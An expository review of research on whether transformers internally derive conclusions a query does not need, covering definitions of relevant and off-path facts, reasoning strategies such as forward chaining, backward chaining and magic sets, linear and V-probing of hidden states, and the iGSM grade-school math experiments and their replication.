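# Whether transformers derive facts the question does not need during deduction

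## What makes a derived fact irrelevant to the question

Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, can do a good deal of it. In an early demonstration, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) gave a transformer facts and rules in English, such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind", and a statement to mark true or false. The premises usually support more conclusions than the one being asked about. A transformer could work out all of them, or only those that lead to the answer, and its reply would look the same either way.

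A model's answer does not show what else the model worked out on the way, or even whether its reasoning was sound. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct final answer does not guarantee a correct proof. Researchers therefore look inside the model for traces of conclusions the answer does not need, but first they have to decide which conclusions count as unneeded.

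### Facts, rules and a query

The simplest setting contains only propositions, each either true or false, with letters for names. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, define the parts. A fact is a proposition that the problem states outright. A rule has one or more premises and a conclusion: if all the premises hold, so does the conclusion. The query is the proposition that the question asks about. It is provable if it is a fact, or if some rule concludes it and all of that rule's premises are themselves provable. (Logicians call these rules definite clauses, a type of Horn clause.)

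Here is a small problem of this kind:

- Fact: A.
- Rules: A implies B; B implies C; A implies E; E implies F; G implies C; X implies Y.
- Query: C.

Forward chaining applies rules to known facts to get new ones. Here it derives B and E from A, then C from B and F from E. The premises establish only A, B, C, E and F. G, X and Y cannot be proved from the premises, but this does not make them false.

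A dependency graph represents this as a network, with one node per proposition and an arrow from each proposition to those that follow directly from it. One path runs from A through B to C, and another runs from A through E to F. G also has an arrow to C. X has an arrow to Y, and neither is connected to any other node.

Once rules can have several premises, plain arrows don't show whether a conclusion needs all the facts pointing to it or only one. C has two incoming arrows because two separate rules lead to it, so proving either premise would be enough. The single rule "B and G imply C" would produce the same two arrows, but C would then have no proof, because G has none. Vompa and Tammet, whose rules have up to three premises, draw propositions as circles and rules as squares, and connect each rule's premises to its square. Opedal and colleagues use a hypergraph, in which one edge can run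 from a set of premises to a conclusion.

### Four kinds of proposition

Two properties sort the eight propositions: whether the premises establish the proposition, and whether some chain of rules leads from it to the query.

| Propositions | Do the premises establish it? | Does it lead to C? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes (C is the query) | necessary |
| E, F | yes | no | off-path facts |
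| G | no | yes | dead end |
| X, Y | no | no | irrelevant and underivable |

E and F are irrelevant because the proof of C does not use them, even though both are as certain as B and E is no harder to derive than B. Whether a model derives E and F therefore distinguishes a model that derives everything from one that derives only what the query requires.

If G were true, it would prove C in one step, so anyone working backwards from the query will reach it. *LAMBADA* (2022) describes this strategy, backward chaining, as splitting a goal into sub-goals until the facts settle them or no rule applies. No rule applies at G, so this line of reasoning stops there. Someone working forwards from A never reaches G.

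Some tests of distraction add rules unrelated to the question. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), for example, mixes a four-step chain with up to 128 extra rules of the form "If Y0 then Y1", intended to share nothing with the chain. If no fact satisfies the conditions of these extra rules, the model cannot derive anything from them. The test then measures whether the extra text throws the model off, not whether the model derives facts it does not need.

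Opedal and colleagues added irrelevant statements to grade-school math problems. These statements could be combined to derive further conclusions that were true but not needed for the answer. When about half of the given statements were irrelevant, about half of the conclusions the models wrote down were irrelevant too. So models do derive irrelevant facts in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The experiments don't show whether models also derive such facts internally, without writing them down.

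Unused material is common in logic data. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) audited several collections of reasoning problems and found that 85 to 90% of the facts in ProofWriter, a set of problems built from facts and rules, go unused.

### The same distinction in arithmetic

Derived facts can also be quantities instead of propositions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial grade-school math problems. In one of their examples, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. (X and Y here are unrelated to the idle rule above.) The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7. The premises also determine that E = 8, but E is an off-path fact because no step towards Y uses it.

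In a problem like this, the quantities needed to find Y are exactly determined, because each quantity has one definition and that definition uses all of its inputs. We can list them by collecting the quantities in Y's definition, then the quantities in their definitions, and so on until only plain numbers are left. Here the search stops at X. There is never a choice between two routes, so everyone who follows this procedure gets the same list.

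The list is exact if definitions are used in only one direction, from inputs to result. Y also equals E − 3 + 2, so a roundabout calculation could pass through E, but it would have to use E's definition in reverse.

Ye and colleagues ask separately whether a quantity is necessary for the answer, whether it depends on some other quantity, whether the solution has already computed it, and what its value is. In the example, the wording of the problem is enough to establish that E depends on X, but finding that E is 8 requires an addition. A model could therefore represent the dependency without computing E.

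### When a proposition has several proofs

Necessary facts are harder to identify in logic problems, because several rules can have the same conclusion. The problem whose query is C has only one proof, provided that rules apply only to facts already established. If G is added to the facts, C follows both from A by way of B and directly from G, which raises the question of whether B is still necessary.

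Whether B is irrelevant depends on whether a relevant fact must appear in at least one proof of C, in every proof, or in the shortest proof. B appears in at least one proof, but not in every proof, because the route through G avoids it, and not in the shortest. G is in the shortest proof but not in every proof. Only C itself is now in every proof. E and F are in no proof of C, so they are irrelevant in all three senses.

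In *On a Notion of Relevance*, Haifani, Koopmann and colleagues call a premise relevant if every proof of the conclusion uses it, semi-relevant if some proof does, and irrelevant if none does. In their example, a particular Mercedes is a luxury sedan with a high-performance engine. Luxury sedans and performance cars both count as executive cars, and a luxury sedan with a high-performance engine counts as a performance car. There are two ways to prove that the Mercedes is an executive car. One uses only the fact that it is a luxury sedan, while the other also uses its engine to show that it is a performance car. The fact that it is a luxury sedan is therefore relevant, the facts about the engine are only semi-relevant, and the fact that some Lamborghini is a performance car is irrelevant. An easy test for relevance in the strict sense is to delete the premise and check whether the conclusion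 still follows.

"In some proof" is a generous standard. The engine fact meets it through a detour that needs the luxury-sedan fact anyway, and Haifani and colleagues show with a similar case that a premise can appear in some proof and yet belong to no minimal set of premises. Circular proofs are a worse problem. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, define a proof as a tree with the conclusion at its root, given facts at its leaves, and a rule behind every step between. Under that definition one conclusion can have infinitely many proofs, because a derivation can repeat a loop any number of times. If we add the rule "F implies A" to the original problem, one proof of C goes from A to E to F, back to A, and then to B and C. E and F are now "in some proof", though nobody would say that the answer needs them. Anyone who adopts this reading has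 to rule out circular proofs first.

Opedal and colleagues count a given statement as irrelevant if no shortest proof contains it. This definition suits a study of efficiency, but it would be a poor guide to what a model did, since a model may use a longer proof that is still sound.

Juran and colleagues take the strictest view, counting a step as mandatory only if every proof contains it. They then show that which steps are mandatory depends on which inferences are allowed. Suppose we want to prove f from a, a implies b, b implies c, and so on up to e implies f. If the only permitted move is to apply a rule to an established fact, all five steps are mandatory. If we may also join two rules into a longer one, the problem has 42 minimal proofs and no mandatory steps, although each proof still uses every premise. For example, we can join "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", then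 apply that to A to get C without establishing B. This way of joining rules, which logicians call hypothetical syllogism and which can also be called rule synthesis, makes the intermediate fact unnecessary but still requires both rules. Allowing more kinds of inference can make steps avoidable, but never makes a new step mandatory.

How much the choice of reading matters depends on the data. In ProofWriter problems of depth 5, Juran and colleagues found that the smallest proof has 5.05 steps on average and that 4.74 of them are in every proof, so the readings nearly agree. In FLD×2, another artificial collection, problems with the same stated depth have a smallest proof of about three steps, of which only about two are mandatory. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) also observed in *multiPRover* that questions with several proofs become more common as the reasoning gets deeper. Necessity is even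 harder to define for solutions in free prose. Lee and Yu (2026) say in *Valid ≠ Necessary* that there is rarely one true list of the necessary steps, so they used a relative standard, planting steps that were valid but less efficient than the originals.

### Reading a transformer's internal states

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. A 50-token prompt in a 12-layer model therefore produces 600 hidden states, and anything the model derives before it writes its first word must be represented in them.

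In most language models, a causal mask lets each token take information only from itself and earlier tokens. The last token of the prompt can therefore draw on the whole prompt, which is why *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reads hidden states there. But if "B implies C" comes before "A implies B" in the text, the tokens of the first sentence cannot use the second. And if the query comes last, the hidden states over the facts and rules are the same for every query. Vompa and Tammet lift this restriction within the problem statement by letting all its tokens exchange information in both directions.

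Researchers cannot interpret hidden states by looking at them, so they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. If the property is whether E follows from the premises, they collect hidden states from many problems, including some where E follows and some where it does not. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but leaves the transformer unchanged. If the probe is then right about problems it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about E in a simple form.

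A probe may have learned to compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the transformer. Ye and colleagues, whose probes include a few extra trainable parameters, guard against this by training the same probes on a transformer with random weights. The probes' accuracy is evidence about the trained model only if it is clearly higher than this baseline.

Even a good probe shows only that information is present, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) states explicitly that this does not mean the model uses it. Researchers test for use with interventions such as patching, which replaces some hidden states with those from another prompt and checks whether the output changes. For example, they could run the model on the problem above and on a copy without the fact A, in which C has no proof, then patch hidden states from the first run into the second. If the answer switches from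 "not provable" to "provable", those states carried information the answer depends on. This is a fair test for B but a poor fit for E, because a sound derivation of C does not use E, whether or not the model has derived it.

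## What each way of reasoning would leave in the model's states

A model can get from A to C in several ways, which leave different traces in its states. Suppose that a model can mark a proposition "true" once it has established the proposition, and "wanted" once it has found that the proposition could help prove the query. Suppose also that each layer applies every rule once, in parallel, to the marks left by earlier layers. Real transformers are less tidy and need some layers to read the text, but these assumptions are enough to work out predictions for the running problem, which has the fact A, the query C, and the rules A implies B, B implies C, A implies E, E implies F, G implies C, and X implies Y.

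### Five strategies on the same problem

Forward chaining starts with A marked true. The first layer marks B and E, and the second marks C and F. The model uses the query only at the end, when it checks whether C is marked. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can work this way by setting the weights of BERT, an early language model, by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, every later layer performs one step of forward chaining, and the last layer also checks the query. With n layers, this model solves any of the paper's problems that needs at most n − 2 steps. The proof does not show that training produces such a model.

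Backward chaining starts with C marked wanted. The first layer finds the two rules that conclude C and marks B and G wanted. The second layer marks A wanted, and since A is a fact, C has a proof. No rule concludes G, so that branch ends. Every rule here has a single premise, so the model could answer after the second layer without marking B true. If a rule had several premises, the model would have to carry results back and check that every premise succeeded. Doing that here marks B true in layer 3 and C true in layer 4. E and F are never marked. This version follows both routes to C at once. The procedure in *LAMBADA* tries one rule at a time and stops at the first success, so if it tried "B implies C" first, it would never check G.

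*Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs* (1986) introduced a database method that uses the query to rewrite rules so that forward chaining derives fewer irrelevant facts. *Enhancing magic sets with an application to ontological reasoning* (Alviano, Leone and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with a database of parents and a query about the ancestors of one person, Mario. Plain forward chaining would work out everybody's ancestors. The rewritten program adds a statement that Mario's ancestors are wanted, and a rule that if someone's ancestors are wanted, so are the ancestors of that person's parents. It also adds a condition to each original rule, so that the rule applies only to people whose ancestors are wanted. The answer to the query stays the same.

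On the running problem, the rewriting starts with C marked as wanted and adds rules such as "if C is wanted, B is wanted". It changes "A implies B" to "if B is wanted and A is true, B is true". The first layer marks B and G as wanted, the second marks A as wanted and B as true, and the third marks C as true. No layer marks E as wanted, so the model does not derive it.

Rule synthesis combines rules before applying them to facts. The first layer joins "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", and joins "A implies E" and "E implies F" into "A implies F". The second layer applies "A implies C" to A and marks C true. As Vompa and Tammet point out, B stays unmarked. F also stays unmarked, although the model now has a rule that would derive it from A in one step. This prediction assumes that the model applies only the rule whose conclusion is the query. If it applied every rule it had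 to A, it would also mark B, E and F.

In the fifth strategy, each node's hidden state holds the set of nodes reachable from it in the dependency graph, and each layer merges sets that connect. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, proposed that small transformers learn this method when trained to find paths through networks. Here A's set starts as B and E, and one merge adds C and F. G's set contains C, and X's contains Y. The model then checks whether any fact's set contains C. It never marks B or E as true, but it does store that Y depends on X, although neither can be proved.

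| Strategy | Marked true | Marked wanted | Also held | Layers here | Layers for a chain of 8 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | A, B, C, E, F | none | nothing | 2 | 8 |
| Backward chaining | A; also B and C if results travel back | A, B, C, G | nothing | 2, or 4 if results travel back | 8, or 16 |
| Forward chaining on wanted propositions only | A, B, C | A, B, C, G | nothing | 3 | 15 |
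| Rule synthesis | A, C | none | A implies C; A implies F | 2 | 4 |
| Reachability from every node | A, C | none | what A, B, E, G and X each lead to | 2 | 4 |

Only unrestricted forward chaining marks E and F as true.

### Direction, relevance and parallelism

A transformer's reasoning can be both parallel and directed towards a goal. Its strategy can work from the facts or from the query, and may or may not use the query to decide what is relevant. It can also carry out many steps in one layer or one step at a time.

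Magic sets rewrite the rules so that forward chaining focuses on facts relevant to the question. According to *Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (2024), running the rewritten rules forward simulates backward chaining on the original ones. Lecture slides on *SLDMagic*, a later variant, describe an exact match, in which each "wanted" statement corresponds to a subgoal of the backward search and each other derived fact corresponds to something the search proves along the way. This is why backward chaining with results carried back has the same marks in the table as forward chaining on wanted propositions, and why a probe that reads only the finished marks could not tell them apart.

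A strategy can also run backwards and ignore the query. Saparov and colleagues note that each node could instead store the nodes from which it can be reached. C's set would then contain B, G and A, and F's set would contain E and A, whatever the query was. Systems built from language models also differ in whether they use the goal during deduction. *LAMBADA* describes two that run forward. One derives every conclusion before comparing them with the goal, while the other, Selection-Inference, uses the goal to choose its facts and rules.

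Evidence that a model does many things at the same time is not evidence that it ignores the query. Restricted forward chaining is goal-directed, yet it can apply every rule with a wanted conclusion in a single layer. Forward chaining can derive B and E in the same layer, or one after the other, as in a written chain of thought.

Using the query makes a detectable difference only if some derivable facts are irrelevant to it. Alviano and colleagues give an example in which a query about a single item makes every item relevant, so the rewriting saves no work. There, restricted and unrestricted forward chaining would leave the same traces in the model's states, and no probe could separate them. A test problem therefore needs irrelevant branches, like the one from A to E to F.

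Efficiency does not settle which strategy to expect. A database takes extra time to compute each irrelevant fact. A transformer processes every token in every layer regardless, and Vompa and Tammet, who count time in layers, observe that a longer input adds width to the computation but not depth. Deriving E alongside B needs no extra layer, whereas first finding out which propositions matter raises the number of layers needed for a chain of eight rules from 8 to 15. But hidden states have limited room, and a model that derives everything has more to store.

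### One layer per step, or fewer

Forward chaining needs a layer for every step in a chain because nothing can follow from B until B is shown to be true. Rules can be joined without waiting for this. Vompa and Tammet give the example of a chain of four rules from A to E (not the E above). The first pass over the rules produces A implies C, B implies D and C implies E. The second joins A implies C with C implies E to get A implies E, and also produces B implies E, which the proof does not need. Each pass doubles the length of the longest rule, so a chain of n rules takes about log₂ n passes, or three for a chain of 8 and ten for a chain of 1,024.

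Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, do the same with reachability, and prove that a transformer can carry it out. Let Rₖ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2ᵏ arrows leads from node i to node j. Then:

- R₀(i, j) holds if there is an arrow from i to j, or if i and j are the same node.
- Rₖ₊₁(i, j) holds if there is some node m for which Rₖ(i, m) and Rₖ(m, j) both hold.

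Their transformer needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph with n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. It also needs one token for each pair of nodes and one blank token for each triple, or about two million blank tokens for 128 nodes. The first layer copies the two nodes named in the query to every token, but the model works out the relations Rₖ without using them, so the relations are the same for every query. The last token looks up the queried pair only in the final layer.

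Such shortcuts are possible even with a causal mask. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a causally masked model can follow a trail of k links through a sequence of symbols with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or five layers for eight links. The models trained for the paper matched this. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the maximum number of steps a model with L attention layers can take if its hidden states are large enough. This limit lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order in which the prompt lists the steps, so for four layers it is between 7 and 13 steps. The limit is lowest when the steps appear in sequence, because each position can then join its own stretch of the chain to only one other in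 each layer. In a better arrangement, a position can join the stretches before and after its own in the same layer, so the length triples.

Given these results, a model that reliably solves chains of eight rules with four layers cannot be deriving one fact per layer. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) reports such a case on a small scale, in which a four-layer model solved four-step problems by performing two reasoning operations in a single layer. But a model with enough layers to derive one fact in each could be using either method.

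Shortcuts of this kind suit rules with one premise. Suppose a rule has three premises, and each is the conclusion of another rule with three premises. Joining them all gives a rule with up to nine premises. If each of the original three premises is the conclusion of two different rules, there are 2³ = 8 such joined rules. Vompa and Tammet warn that the number of joined rules can grow exponentially, and their trained models do need more layers when rules have three premises than when they have one. Merrill and Sabharwal add that, in theory, transformers of logarithmic depth cannot in general decide what follows from rules with several premises, unless the complexity classes NC and P are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. For problems with these rules, chaining facts step by step is the more plausible strategy.

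### What a reading of an off-path fact can decide

The case for probing off-path facts rests on three assumptions:

- A model that derives everything has the off-path facts in its hidden states.
- A model that derives only what the query calls for does not.
- A probe finds what the hidden states contain, and nothing else.

If all three hold, reading E and F shows which kind of model it is. Each of them has exceptions.

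Rule synthesis can be exhaustive without leaving off-path facts behind. It can go through both branches of the running problem, joining everything it can, and never mark E. The same is true of reachability sets. A model can also derive a fact and then delete it. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions reset intermediate values to zero after use to keep them from interfering with later layers. If a trained model did this, a probe would find E in a middle layer but not in the last one. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model could use the token for E in the rule "A implies E" to record that E is true, so that later layers can find it there. They probed every token of the problem because a probe on the last token alone could miss such a fact.

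A goal-directed model can still leave off-path facts at some dead ends. G is not one of them, because a backward search marks it as a goal but never as true, so a probe for truth should not respond to it. But suppose the problem also contains the fact K and the rules "K implies H" and "H and G imply C". Working back from C, the model must prove H and G. It proves H from K and then fails to prove G. The goal-directed search has now derived H, a fact that no proof of C uses. If the search had tried G first, it might never have tried H. Magic sets use this ordering by pursuing one premise only for cases in which an earlier premise has succeeded. For a clean test, researchers need off-path facts like E and F, from which no chain of rules leads to the query.

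The probe may itself compute that E is true from A and "A implies E", or it may rely on a correlation. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding rules can never make a provable proposition unprovable, so propositions tend to be provable more often in problems with more rules. In randomly generated problems, Vompa and Tammet found a correlation of 0.43 between how often the query appears in a problem and whether it can be proved, which fell to 0.08 when the data was balanced. A probe that only counted mentions of E could beat chance on the unbalanced data.

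A probe can also make the opposite error and miss a fact that is there. Vompa and Tammet cite theoretical results on how many dimensions a hidden state needs to hold s true facts out of a larger number of possible ones. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the minimum grows in proportion to s if any kind of probe is allowed, but in the worst case in proportion to s² if the probe must be linear. A linear probe is therefore most likely to miss facts in a model that derives everything, because such a model holds more facts at once. Using a more flexible probe is not a simple fix. Vompa and Tammet also cite a result that a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network cannot do the task.

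The model might also derive nothing, a possibility the argument above leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT instead of setting its weights by hand, it solved 95.5% of six-step problems from the same generator as its training data, but only 57.3% from a different generator of the same type of problem. They concluded that it had learned statistical patterns rather than deduction. A probe might well find no off-path facts in such a model, and anyone applying the argument above would then wrongly class it as goal-directed.

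Reading B as well as E from the model's states partly solves this problem. Both are one step from A, so they should be equally hard for a model to derive unless relevance to the question makes a difference.

| Is B readable? | Is E readable? | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | unrestricted forward chaining, or a probe that does the work itself |
| yes | no | forward chaining on wanted propositions only, or backward chaining with results carried back |
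| no | no | rule synthesis, reachability sets, backward chaining that stops at A, statistical patterns, or a code that the probe cannot read |
| no | yes | none of the five strategies; more likely a flaw in the probe or the data |

Real results may fall between these rows, because a model may use more than one method. Vompa and Tammet allow for this possibility, as do Saparov and colleagues.

### When the model sees the query

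A model can select what is relevant only once it has the query. Suppose two prompts contain the same facts and rules, but one ends with the query C and the other with the query F. Under a causal mask, the hidden states before the query are identical in both prompts at every layer. If the model derives E there, it does so in both prompts, even though E is needed for F and not for C. Finding E at those tokens shows that the model derives conclusions in advance, but not that it would disregard a query it had already seen.

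When the query comes last, the model can select the facts it needs only at the query's tokens. This selection can start before the later layers, because in each layer the query's tokens can use what the earlier tokens held after the previous layer. A backward search from C to B to A could therefore run entirely at the query's tokens, while the tokens of the facts and rules carry out forward chaining or no deduction at all. The same model could be exhaustive at some tokens and goal-directed at others, so the result of a probe would depend on which tokens it read.

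If the query comes first, every later token can use it from the first layer on, but the order of the rules still limits what the model can select. Suppose the prompt gives the query C, then A, then "A implies B", and only then "B implies C". The model's states at the tokens of "A implies B" cannot reflect that B leads to C, because that rule comes later, so the model has no basis for selecting B over E, which A also implies. Listing the rules in reverse solves this. If "B implies C" comes before "A implies B", and "E implies F" before "A implies E", then the states at the rules about A can reflect that B leads to the query and that E leads only to F (provided that the problems always follow this order). But the reverse order makes forward chaining harder, since the tokens of "B implies C" can no longer use the fact that A implies B.

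None of this applies to models without a causal mask, in which every token can use the query from the start. Examples are the BERT model of Zhang and colleagues and the models of Saparov and colleagues. In Vompa and Tammet's experiments, removing the mask within the problem statement raised accuracy without a chain of thought by about 8 percentage points on average, on problems that came from a different generator but were no larger or deeper than those in training. If a probe finds off-path facts in such a model, the late arrival of the query cannot explain them.

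For models with a causal mask, researchers could compare prompts that put the query first with prompts that put it last. They would train one model on both orders, so that neither is unfamiliar, and read B and E at the same tokens each time. If B is readable in both orders but E only with the query last, the model derives E only when it cannot use the query to select facts. If E is readable in both, the model derives it regardless of the query. Putting the query last also provides a check on the method, because at the tokens before the query the model cannot treat B and E differently based on relevance. If B is still easier to read there, the difference must come from the probe or the data, for example because the generator mentions necessary facts more often.

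With the query first, an even closer comparison keeps every fact and rule in place and changes only the query, from C to F. E then becomes necessary and B becomes off-path, although both are still one step from A. If E is readable only when the query is F, and B only when it is C, only the query can account for the change.

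## Planning the necessary quantities in grade-school math

The 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which framed the question of what a transformer works out beyond the answer, also included a test that kept a problem's text and changed only the query. They trained small transformers on artificial math problems, checked which quantities the models computed in their written solutions, and probed the models before they had written anything. The models mostly used the query to choose what to write. These tests do not show whether the models also worked out unnecessary values without writing them down.

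### Problems with an exact list of necessary quantities

Existing collections of word problems were too small for training a model from scratch, and models trained on internet text may already have been trained on them. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote iGSM, a program that generates unlimited problems loosely modelled on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. Each problem describes a layered world, such as schools that contain classrooms that contain backpacks. It gives most quantities one sentence each, such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13," but leaves totals for the model to work out. To find a school's total number of backpacks, the model must have learned from other problems which items count as backpacks, and must multiply the number of classrooms by the number of backpacks in each.

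All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. Every number stays between 0 and 22, and a wrong answer is unlikely to be a mere slip in arithmetic. One of the paper's examples asks for the number of backpacks at Central High:

| Quantity | Definition | Value | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio | 17 | 17 | yes |
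| Messenger backpacks per film studio | 13 | 13 | yes |
| Film studios at Central High | sum of the two above | 7 | yes |
| School daypacks per film studio | 12 + messenger backpacks per film studio + film studios at Central High | 9 | yes |
| Backpacks per film studio | unstated total: school daypacks + messenger backpacks | 22 | yes |
| Backpacks at Central High | unstated total: film studios × backpacks per film studio | 16 | the query |
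| Film studios at Riverview High | 5 × (backpacks per film studio + school daypacks per dance studio) | 11 | no |
| Dance studios at Riverview High | sum of four quantities, including backpacks at Central High | 14 | no |

The text determines all eight values, but the two for Riverview High are off-path facts.

The generator first draws the necessary part of the dependency graph, with the queried quantity at its end, and then adds the other quantities. About half of these take their inputs only from random numbers and from other added quantities unconnected to the necessary part. The rest can use any inputs, and both Riverview quantities are of this kind. The program then shuffles the sentences and puts the question before or after them. The solutions the model trains on compute only the necessary quantities, one per sentence, each after its inputs.

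Ye and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution, which is seven for the example above. Their medium problems have up to 15 operations in training and 23 in testing, and their hard problems have up to 21 in training and 32 in testing. The longer test problems need more reasoning steps than any training problem, but Ye and colleagues kept the problem texts to a similar length, so the models were not also tested on unusually long inputs. Test problems also follow solution patterns that never occur in training.

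Their main model has the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers, a causal mask and a newer way of encoding word positions. Each hidden state consists of 768 numbers. They trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of difficulty (medium or hard) and position of the question, using only iGSM problems.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to nearly all of this. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) calls the problems gibberish and points out that, because their arithmetic is modulo 23, seven children who each have 20 cookies have two cookies in total. He argues that a model trained on them is not a language model and reveals almost nothing about how real ones handle real word problems. But he adds that he would not have written his critique if the paper had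 been presented as a study of transformers solving arithmetic constraints modulo 23. Such a study is enough to test whether transformers derive facts they don't need, because the generator provides an exact list of the necessary quantities for every problem, which natural word problems rarely have.

### What the models wrote

Ye and colleagues distinguish two skills by which quantities a model computes in its written solution. A model with a "level-0" skill derives exhaustively, computing every quantity it can until it reaches the answer, while a model with a "level-1" skill is goal-directed and computes only the necessary quantities.

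The models had the level-1 skill of computing only the quantities the question needs. When the question came last, the hard model solved 99.4% of problems with 21 operations and 82.8% of those with 32, counting a solution only if every step was right. Its correct solutions averaged 0.01 or fewer unnecessary quantities at every difficulty level.

For a stricter test, they generated a problem as usual and then drew a new query from it. The hard model solved 91.3% of these re-asked problems when the original had 28 operations. Unnecessary quantities appeared more often in this test, rising to an average of 0.44 per correct solution when the original problem had 32 operations. In the medium models, the average never exceeded 0.16.

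Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the medium experiment with a model of the same design to find out where the short solutions come from. They changed the training solutions so that each computed every quantity in the problem, in a random workable order. On 15-operation problems, which contain an average of 2.66 unnecessary quantities, the model then computed an average of 2.45 of them. This fell to 1.20 when one in ten training solutions computed only the necessary quantities. The model therefore learns level-1 behaviour from its training solutions, so this behaviour is not evidence that transformers prefer to derive only what they need.

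They also found that half of the 20-operation problems in the original test include no unnecessary quantities, so the model has few chances to fail. They built larger problems, which typically contain 6 to 11 unnecessary sentences, and tested the model trained on standard solutions on them. Only 1.3% of its correct solutions to 20-operation problems contained an unnecessary quantity, so the model can leave out unnecessary quantities even when a problem includes many.

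Their main objection is that the original query always sits at the end of the dependency graph, so a model could appear to select what the query needs while only computing towards the end. The generator does not quite guarantee this position, because an unnecessary quantity can depend on the query. In the example above, the number of dance studios at Riverview High depends on it, so a model that computed towards the end of the graph would continue past the query. But the query always comes last among the necessary quantities, and a model could learn to favour the chain that leads to it.

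Re-asked problems show how strong the bias is. On problems generated with 20 operations, a new query raised the share of correct solutions with at least one unnecessary quantity from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in the larger problems. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities belonged to the original query's chain, although this chain supplied only 18 to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails once the query moves. Their figures also support a milder conclusion. A model that ignored the new query would have gone on computing the old chain every time, whereas more than 90% of the correct solutions contained nothing unnecessary. The model does use the query to select, with a pull towards the chain that training queries always required. (These shares leave out the problems it got wrong, which were about a quarter of the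 larger re-asked ones.)

The replication was less accurate on long problems. Ye and colleagues reported fully correct solutions to 76.8% of medium problems with 23 operations, but Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7%, and 41.3% after training for twice as long. At 15 operations, the two studies nearly agree, with 99.1% and 98.3%. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the replication's correct answers came from invalid solutions, such as one in which a step used the wrong inputs but a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The findings within the training range are therefore better supported than those beyond it.

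### Asking a frozen model about one quantity

To find out how the models select quantities, Ye and colleagues probed six properties. They probed the first two below before the solution begins, and the other four at its start or after any of its sentences.

| Name in the paper | What the probe has to predict |
|---|---|
| nece(A) | whether A is necessary for the query |
| dep(A, B) | whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities |
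| known(A) | whether the solution has already computed A |
| value(A) | the value of A, or "not yet computed" |
| can_next(A) | whether the solution has computed all of A's inputs, so that A could come next |
| nece_next(A) | whether A could come next and is also necessary |

None of the six probes can reveal whether the model has silently worked out the value of an unnecessary quantity. The correct label for value(A) is "not yet computed" until the solution writes A out, even though the problem's text determines A from the start. Training solutions never write out unnecessary quantities, so the label for the film studios at Riverview High is always "not yet computed", never the actual value, 11. If the model's hidden states did contain the 11, training would teach the probe to ignore it. For unnecessary quantities, the probes did find information about which quantities depend on which others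 and which are ready to be computed. This led Ye and colleagues to claim a further, "level-2" skill.

An ordinary linear probe answers one fixed question about a hidden state. Here the question concerns a particular quantity, and there are about 100,000 possible names. The method that Ye and colleagues devised, V-probing (V for variable), puts the name into the prompt:

1. Cut the text off at the point of interest, for example right after the question.
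2. Append the name of the quantity, such as "Central High's Film Studio", between a start marker and an end marker.
3. Freeze the trained model. The only change allowed inside it is a rank-8 update to the input embedding, the table that turns each token into its first vector. Rank 8 means that the update can shift these vectors along only 8 directions, in a space of 768 dimensions.
4. Run the model, take the hidden state of the end marker after the last layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the property from it. The update in step 3 is trained together with the classifier.
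5. Do the same with a randomly initialised transformer and compare the accuracies.

Ye and colleagues report that the trained models did far better than the random one, except on some of the longest problems. A later use of the method shows why this comparison is worth making each time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, applied V-probing to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, with an even smaller update of rank 4. On true-or-false logic puzzles, probe accuracy for a randomly initialised model was 51 to 54%, hardly better than guessing. But on the multiple-choice version of a deduction task, it was 35 to 57%, where guessing gives 25%. The trained model reached 89 to 100% on that task, so most of the signal came from the model's own weights, but the probe had clearly learned part of the task by itself.

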